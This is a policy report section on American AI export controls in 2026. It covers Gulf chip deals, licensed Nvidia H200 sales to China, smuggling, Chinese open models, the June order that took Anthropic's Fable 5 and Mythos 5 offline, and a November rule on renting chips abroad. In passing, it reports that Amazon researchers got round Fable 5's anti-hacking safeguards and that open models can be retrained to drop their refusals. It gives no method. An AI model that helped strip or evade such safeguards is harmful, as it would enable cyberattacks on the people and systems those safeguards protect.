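Emirati officials describe the chip approvals as an agreement between partners. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said in Khaleej Times that they followed "sustained engagement between both governments". The facts support much of this. The UAE negotiated for months, offered investment it could have withheld, and got chips it badly wanted. If consent means accepting terms after having a chance to bargain over them, the UAE consented, and so did Saudi Arabia, though less is public about its terms.

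But they accepted these conditions to get a licence, and neither country had any part in the decision to require an American licence for chips sold to the Gulf. On the same day that it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" American export law. A Gulf state could therefore accept American conditions, take a legal risk on scarce Chinese chips, or do without. Whether consent under that kind of pressure makes a rule legitimate is disputed, but it is weaker than the consent of a state that helps to write a treaty.

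The deals also depend unusually heavily on US goodwill. BIS can add a company to the UAE's list or remove it without Emirati agreement, much as it imposed new licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in November 2026. Residents of the Gulf states, whose data and public services may run on these chips, cannot judge what their governments accepted while the detailed terms stay private.

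Bargaining also works best for countries with something to offer. The UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States and has a military partnership with it. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that needed licences for advanced chips before November 2026, and most of them could not match the UAE's offer. Under the Diffusion Rule, a poor country in the middle group would have had no more say in the rule than anyone else, but it would at least have had a published allowance and a presumption that BIS would approve sales up to that amount.

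Even the UAE's position is partly temporary. The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts before then, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026).

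## Nvidia H200 sales to China under licence, and the ways round the controls

While the Gulf states bargained for chips, the Trump administration also opened a legal route for selling them to China, the main target of the chip controls. In December 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) wrote the decision into regulation on January 15, 2026. Licensing officers, who had previously presumed that they would refuse such sales, now decide case by case.

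The US government worries more about China than about any other buyer, and China also has the most ways to do without American permission. The H200 case is therefore a good test of how far a risk level set in Washington reaches.

### The performance limits

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit two existing products. The TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 that BIS had used as its main licensing threshold since October 2023. Nvidia's newer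 and faster Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

BIS said the conditions should ensure that the destination's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", but it did not estimate what a Chinese developer could do with chips of this speed. Under this standard, the acceptable level of danger depends on the American lead and rises whenever American companies move to better chips.

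The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial for the other arms-embargoed countries, for chips re-exported from a third country, and for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Alibaba could therefore apply for H200s in Hangzhou without a presumption of denial, but not for the same chips in Singapore. A university in Haiti, which is on the arms-embargo list, would also face that presumption.

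### Conditions that concern danger

Under the licence conditions, the seller must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Parties on BIS's blacklists may not take part in the sale or use the chips remotely.

The Chinese buyer has to describe its physical security and its know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, which must screen out barred remote users. If it plans to rent out the chips, the seller must also give BIS a list of intended remote customers from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, including companies based elsewhere whose parent companies are in those places.

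None of these conditions limits what an approved user may build. A Chinese company that passes the checks can train a model of any size and does not have to test it for dangerous abilities. Under the abandoned Diffusion Rule, a validated data centre in Brazil would have needed BIS's permission to train a model above the threshold for advanced AI.

One licence condition does apply to models. A buyer that rents out computing power must promise not to transfer model weights trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and publishes many of its Qwen models, from publishing any it trained on licensed H200s. But BIS does not mention publication, and an outsider would struggle to prove which chips a developer had used.

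BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but much of the information in them comes from the buyer. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) cites a Reuters report that H200s went to a blacklisted Chinese university with close links to China's military in October 2026. One case doesn't show how often the checks fail, but this is the kind of sale they most obviously ought to prevent.

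### Conditions that concern supply and revenue

Other conditions protect American customers' supply, and would make as much sense for a scarce product that posed no danger. The seller must show that its exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that chip factories will not divert capacity from American users to fill Chinese orders.

The cap on volume is harder to classify. For each product, the TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch to the date of the licence application. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese buyers could have up to 500,000. The cap preserves an American lead in that chip, which BIS describes as a security aim, but it isn't tied to how much computing power would be dangerous. The Chinese allowance grows with American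 purchases, even if 500,000 chips were already enough to train a dangerous model.

To help enforce the performance limits, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before export and confirm that the chips are no faster than the licence application states. The test must take place in the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through the country on its way to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports a 25% tariff on eligible H200s that enter the United States before going on to China, so this route can also raise revenue. Trump's plan for the sales had included a 25% fee for the government.

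### Chinese companies and the draft conditions

BIS issued the rule without inviting public comment, as the Export Control Reform Act allows, but some Chinese companies saw draft conditions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) summarises closed-door testimony from Nvidia's top lawyer. In early 2026, Teter received proposed security conditions for the H200 sales from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and shared them with Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps Tencent and Baidu. The companies suggested edits, and he presented their position on a call with several American agencies.

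In its heading, the committee claims that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions. That goes further than the testimony it summarises, since Khaleej Times found it unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the edits. The department replied that agencies have long discussed proposed licence conditions with applicants, and that the result "protected national security".

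Even by the department's account, these companies had a more direct channel for their views on the Diffusion Rule than most governments did, because they were customers. A country that buys few chips would have had no Nvidia lawyer to pass its views to officials in Washington.

### Approvals, deliveries and Beijing's import limits

BIS approved far more chips than reached Chinese data centres. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), sellers applied between December 2025 and May 2026 to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000. Shipping all the approved chips under the 50% cap would have required American customers to have received at least 1.76 million of the same products.

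Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, and together they account for about 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risk. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. The department says it imposed significant security requirements.

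Alibaba alone was approved to buy 75,000 H200s, one and a half times the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have let BIS license for all of Brazil over three years. A single cluster of that many chips, running at 40% of peak speed, would pass 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for controlling model weights, in about 39 days.

By May, BIS had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none. On July 14, Kessler told the House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). He also called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

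The main obstacle by then was the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. In July, officials told companies that they could import limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should give Chinese processors priority for running those models. The total could be fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of what BIS had approved. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. Most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

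By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were stockpiled in Hong Kong, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The Hong Kong stockpile is equivalent to more than four times what Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, for the quarter ending October 25. That would be $4,000 each for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of their price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sales, or the sources overstated it.

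On November 17, Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping these products to China and had excluded them from its sales forecast. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The week before, during a smuggling investigation into Nvidia's customer Megaspeed, Nvidia's board had removed chief executive Jensen Huang, the most prominent advocate of sales to China. The board reinstated him on November 23 after President Trump intervened, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

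For most of 2026, a Chinese company needed permission from two governments, and the stricter one decided how many chips it got. For the H200 that was usually Beijing, which was concerned about dependence on American technology, not the danger of AI. Kessler had defended the sales in January by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and Huang had long argued that keeping American firms out would help their Chinese competitors. The Chinese government evidently followed the same reasoning and limited imports because of it.

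Chinese companies also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. Limiting the speed of each chip does little to restrict the total computing power a company can buy, though slower chips are less efficient for training large models.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. It relied on indirect evidence such as press investigations of smuggling networks. The *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews, and concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.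 If a smuggled chip cost $40,000 to $60,000, $1 billion would buy about 17,000 to 25,000 chips, or 70,000 to 100,000 a year at the same pace.

Both estimates predate the H200 licences. At the low end, smuggled chips would supply one cluster like those several Chinese companies assembled legally in 2026. At the high end, they would exceed all the H200s Beijing was expected to let in.

By the end of October 2026, sellers on China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's sources. Servers with the banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million). Buyers could find restricted chips, but the prices suggest that supply was well short of demand. The H200 price partly reflects Beijing's import limits and growing demand for AI, so it doesn't show the effect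 of American enforcement alone.

Enforcement has been weak in places. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance addressing a possible loophole that might have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies obtain Blackwell chips. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, complained that the guidance let the companies keep the chips. Kessler answered that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves.

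Teter's testimony raises doubts about the sellers too. According to the committee's summary, he said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. He also questioned whether it mattered if licensed chips changed hands within China. It does matter, because the rule's ban on military users would achieve little if the first buyer could quietly pass the chips on.

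### Chinese-made chips

Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, less than a twentieth of Nvidia's total, but its output was growing. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double the year before. A 910C has about 80% of an H100's theoretical peak speed, so the plan amounted to about 480,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia shipped about six times that in the last quarter of 2025 alone. Huawei's plan may have proved optimistic, because American controls restrict the machines that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips.

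Peak speed also makes the Chinese chips look better than they are. CNA reported in November 2026 that they had yet to match some of the H200's capabilities, which made the H200 useful for training models, especially with Nvidia's software. This fits the Chinese government's policy of allowing some H200s for training while steering companies towards domestic chips for running models, a task that is easier to spread across slower hardware.

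James reported in August that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market. This is weak evidence of their quality, because Washington blocked Nvidia's best products and Beijing restricted the next best. But control of the market gives Chinese manufacturers guaranteed customers and money to develop the next generation of chips, which can reduce China's need for foreign ones.

### Open-weight models

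Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. A user in Kenya who downloads one needs no American licence and does not have to wait for the developer to meet European conditions. The developer cannot withdraw copies that people already have, and users can retrain a model to remove its refusals.

Running an open model takes far less hardware than training it. Kimi K2 (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes and fit in the memory of four H200s, so a university could run the model on a single server. Serving millions of people would still take thousands of chips, so the chip controls limit how widely a country can use an open model more than whether it can use one at all.

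Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese developers had taken an average of seven months since 2023 to match each new American best, with a range of four to 14 months. It compared models using a single capability score that combined many benchmark results. The estimate covers all Chinese models, but the leading ones are nearly all open. Benchmark scores can overstate a model's practical ability, particularly if its developer trained it with those tests in mind, so the true lag may be longer.

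On this estimate, when an American company restricts a dangerous capability or Washington limits access to it, a model of similar general ability is likely to be freely available within a year or so. Export controls can affect how soon that happens, but they cannot permanently limit the danger to people in other countries. That would require Chinese developers or their government to decide not to publish such models.

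### What delay and cost achieve

Supporters of the controls can accept all of this and still defend them. Seven months gives software companies time to fix vulnerabilities that a new model can find, and gives health agencies time to prepare for misuse of a model with extensive knowledge of biology. Higher chip prices also slow training. Suppose a Chinese developer has $375 million to spend on H200s. At the unofficial price of late 2025, about $37,500 a chip including its share of the server, it could buy 10,000 and pass 10^25 operations in about 29 days. At three times the price, it could buy a third as many, and the same training run would take nearly three months.

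Chinese companies' behaviour supports this argument. They would hardly have sought millions of American chips, or paid triple for smuggled ones, if Huawei's were as good. Nvidia chips they rented abroad supplied 24% of China's AI computing power, by one estimate in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody can observe how far they would have got without them.

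But the benefit of delay depends on how the time is used. American developers keep training more capable models, and the controls do not require them to make those models safer. For a country without a frontier developer, slower Chinese AI development means fewer sources of dangerous models for a while, and perhaps more reliance on the remaining developers.

American controls affect almost every country, but they do not hold all of them to the same risk level. China makes some of its own chips, trains its own models, and was confident enough to turn away H200s that Washington had approved. Malaysia has no comparable chip industry, and in November 2026 BIS made its access to advanced American chips subject to new licences. If it turns to Huawei, it will find few spare Ascend chips to buy, and the US has warned that using them may break American law. The controls therefore constrain dependent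 states more than the rival they target. A dependent state can still download an open Chinese model, but it then accepts a level of danger chosen by a company in Beijing or Hangzhou.

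## The June 2026 US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Chip controls limit what people abroad can build and run themselves, but most people who use leading American models do so over the internet, on the developer's servers. Until June 2026, the developers decided who could have this access. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals everywhere from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

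The department withdrew the order 18 days later. It has not since published a general rule on foreign access to such models, but the government now has much more influence over how American developers release them.

### From release to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with filters that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic and the US government therefore both accepted that the model could do serious harm without safeguards, but they disagreed about whether Fable 5's were good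 enough.

The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private testers had spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release. Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round some of the safeguards.

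At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Under American export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore covered a hospital in Nairobi, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

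Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online, so a software company in Lagos could go back to the model it had used the week before. This made the loss much less severe than a complete cut-off.

### Two accounts of the risk

David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side, presenting the order as a reluctant last resort. In Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a grave weakness, officials asked the company to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

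In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed this kind of assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models.

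Anthropic answered that its safeguards made the remaining risk comparable to that of models already on the market. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a problem. It also said that weaker models could produce the results in Amazon's report, including Kimi K2.7, a later version of the Chinese model described above. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company.

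Anthropic's comparison with other models came from its own tests, and it had an interest in the result because it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public a few weeks earlier. The government has not published its assessment. Anthropic says that CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But the comparison with weaker models covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and officials had reason to worry about what a well-funded intelligence service might obtain later.

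The US government's dispute with Anthropic makes its motives for the order harder to judge. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order, and officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The security concern may still have been sincere, but a government in Delhi or Berlin could not tell whether its citizens had lost the models because they were dangerous or because of a political dispute in Washington.

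### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick partly relaxed the order by waiving the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in Annex A of his letter, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list contained more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he left Fable 5 barred and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

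On June 30, Lutnick announced that BIS had withdrawn the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The public, in the US and abroad | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | Nobody | Nobody |
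| June 26 to 30 | Nobody | Listed US institutions, including their foreign staff |
| From July 1 | The public, in the US and abroad | Listed US institutions, with others under discussion |

From late June, a French engineer could use Mythos 5 at a listed American bank but not at a French one. BIS's list of approved chip buyers in the UAE similarly favours American companies. The June 30 decision removed the licence requirement but did not restore the model for Anthropic's other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Anthropic said that it was still coordinating with the US government on their access.

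Lutnick attached conditions to the withdrawal. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

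Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. It promised designated government partners early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that the partners could test the models and their safeguards before release. It also promised to share information quickly about serious failures of those safeguards, give the government computing power for testing and research, and help write a voluntary industry standard.

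Anthropic had also trained a new filter, with the US government's help, that blocks the problem Amazon reported in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admits that the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A programmer in Nairobi now has more of these requests blocked because of a negotiation between Anthropic and the US government, in which Kenya's government had no part.

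The June 12 order was a chokepoint in Farrell and Newman's sense. The promise to report malicious activity resembles their panopticon effect, because the reported terms don't limit it to users in the United States.

### "Is informed" letters

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS require a named company to get a licence without first publishing a rule. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular Chinese buyers, and public restrictions have often followed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the method was familiar but that its breadth was unprecedented, since the letter covered every foreign national in the world.

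Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second was a section of the export regulations that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

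The second ground fits the stated worry about espionage but not the scope of the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but says that BIS had never used these provisions to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The best defence of the scope is the practical one that a spy can use a false name or a front company in Canada, and Anthropic would have had the same difficulty checking who its users were if the ban had covered only Chinese and Russian nationals.

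Kessler told the committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter. The State Department, which deals with foreign governments, therefore had no formal say in a decision that affected users in nearly every country.

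Four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, had raised a related objection on June 18. The 2018 Act requires agency consultation and public notice for identifying an emerging technology, and they asked whether the department had followed this process. They also asked whether the worrying ability was unique to Anthropic, what evidence officials had relied on, and whether a general rule would follow. Kessler's July answer addressed the letter but did not settle whether the Act's separate process applied.

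### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export law normally applies when something leaves the country, as it would if Anthropic sent a copy of Fable 5's weights to a company in Toronto. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an American engineer who shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague in Boston counts as exporting it to Canada.

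A user of Fable 5 receives neither its weights nor its code, so the dispute is about what, if anything, Anthropic exports when the model answers a question. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

The weights are the easiest item to bring under export law, but they stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not people who only use the model. He adds that it could lock out researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards. The June 26 letter did exempt the company's foreign staff.

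The second possibility is that particular answers are exports. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This reading fits the government's concern best because it would cover only dangerous help. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help to make.

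BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export controls to remote use, but the Senate had not. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

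The government's best reply is that developers can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If enough questions can extract much of a model's ability, access starts to resemble a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, recover the source code from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility of copying a model through its answers should not make access to it a deemed export.

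The analogy is good but imperfect, because BIS chose to write the exclusion for object code into its regulations and could choose differently for AI models by publishing a rule. The objection is therefore strongest against what BIS did in June, when it applied a new reading of old rules to one company without notice.

No court has ruled on whether the order exceeded the department's authority. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, made that argument in a lawsuit filed on June 23. BIS withdrew the order a week later, so the company could use Fable 5 again and had much less reason to pursue the case.

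### The danger that justified control

Lutnick gave no threshold for when a model becomes too dangerous for foreigners. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two tests that officials might have applied. Under an incremental-risk test, a government considers only the risk a model adds beyond that of tools already available elsewhere. Under a capability test, it restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models have the same ability.

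Anthropic's defence and the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights both relied on the first test. If Anthropic was right about the Amazon report, the June order was far stricter than the Diffusion Rule, and the risk level for foreign users was close to zero for known weaknesses in Fable 5.

Hoefer also takes the capability test seriously, because a government cannot recall an ability once it has spread, and an official who waits for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may act too late. He notes that this test is also easier to administer, since officials can check whether a model has an ability without knowing what every other model can do. He expects this convenience to push agencies towards broader control.

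Either test could be defensible if a government announced it in advance and applied it to everyone. In June, BIS restricted one company's models and left comparable ones on sale. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use existing law to give such models their own temporary entry on the control list, with published technical limits. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the standards and the process. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous releases, with protections against political favouritism.

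### Allies and customers abroad

Semafor reported that European officials and other American allies were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. Axios wrote that the sudden loss of the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. The order's licence requirement made no exception for allied governments, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards.

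Indian companies are exposed in a different way, because they use American models to build services for customers in other countries. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian IT company, will provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and use it in products for banks, healthcare providers and public bodies. A similar order covering the models in those products could interrupt services in countries that have no contract with Anthropic.

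A better contract offers limited protection. Anthropic could promise notice, a refund or a replacement model, but it could not lawfully keep serving a customer in Mumbai against an order backed by criminal penalties. A promise of notice would have helped little in June, because Anthropic itself received none.

Governments could instead develop their own models, which Washington could not switch off. This takes years and a lot of computing power, and a European developer would still depend on American export policy for its chips. A country can use open Chinese models much sooner. Kimi K2.7's results in Anthropic's tests suggest that these models are adequate for some security work, though their safeguards are easier to remove.

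Few countries, mainly large economies, have enough trade leverage to make a credible threat. The EU could threaten American companies' access to its market, but barring Anthropic from Europe would have cut off the same users as the American order. A threat against other American exports might have more effect but could cause a wider trade dispute.

### Access rules since June

The government was already preparing a voluntary scheme when it sent the letter. In an executive order of June 2, President Trump told agencies to create a framework under which developers could give officials access to frontier models up to 30 days before release and work with them to choose "trusted partners" for early use. Kessler told Congress that this was the current framework. Although the scheme was voluntary, he also reminded companies that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models"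 if they did not follow it.

At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The release came on June 26, the day Mythos 5 received partial relief, and OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

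Officials finished the framework on August 1 and showed it only to selected technology companies. Smaller and open-source developers had mostly not seen it. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that nobody outside could tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's institute tests American models before release. If the framework prevents such sharing, Britain would lose one of the few ways an outside government has to examine a model before its citizens use it.

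Six American technology companies signed an accord at the White House on September 29, agreeing to internal controls and outside audits. The accord creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a new rule in November. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's limits on remote access to chips and servers but does not mention access to finished models. The rule also repealed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so BIS no longer has a published threshold for restricting a model, though the threat of restriction by private letter remains.

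## The November 2026 rule on renting AI chips in foreign data centres

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent time in other companies' data centres on powerful chips that American law barred them from buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of that route on November 19 with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, including those whose owners, staff and customers have no American connection apart from the chips.

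BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of the five is under an American arms embargo, but all are now subject to a limit that Washington wrote mainly with China in mind.

### How renting stayed outside the controls

BIS advised in 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. It reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

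This advice mattered little until BIS began to restrict AI chips in 2022. After that, a Chinese company could not buy an H100 but could apparently rent one in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand then moved to China's neighbours. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, well above where the size of their economies would place them. Mint reported an estimate that Nvidia chips rented abroad came to supply about a quarter of China's AI computing power.

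American officials tried several times to deal with this. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those that trained large models that could be used for harmful hacking. The proposal would have covered American providers and their foreign resellers, but not an independent Malaysian company that had bought its own chips.

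In May 2025, BIS warned data centres about training models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. According to Mondaq, BIS called such work a red flag for military-intelligence use or weapons of mass destruction. BIS also said it could put a foreign company on its blacklist, the Entity List, for training a model that might support such uses. But it did not ban renting out the chips, and a Chinese company that wanted an ordinary chatbot could argue that the warning did not apply to it.

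The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 to 22, would have been a broader solution. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the vote partly to a perceived gap in BIS's powers. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its own rule, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate passes it first.

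The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and large Nvidia customer, added to the pressure. American investigators suspected it of helping to smuggle chips to China. The Vanguard USA repeats a TechCrunch report that the case involved an alleged Chinese spy and that the US government had wanted to blacklist the company. These are allegations, but they show why officials found it hard to separate renting from smuggling. When a data centre buys thousands of chips for Chinese customers, the import figures look much the same whether the chips stay there or are smuggled out.

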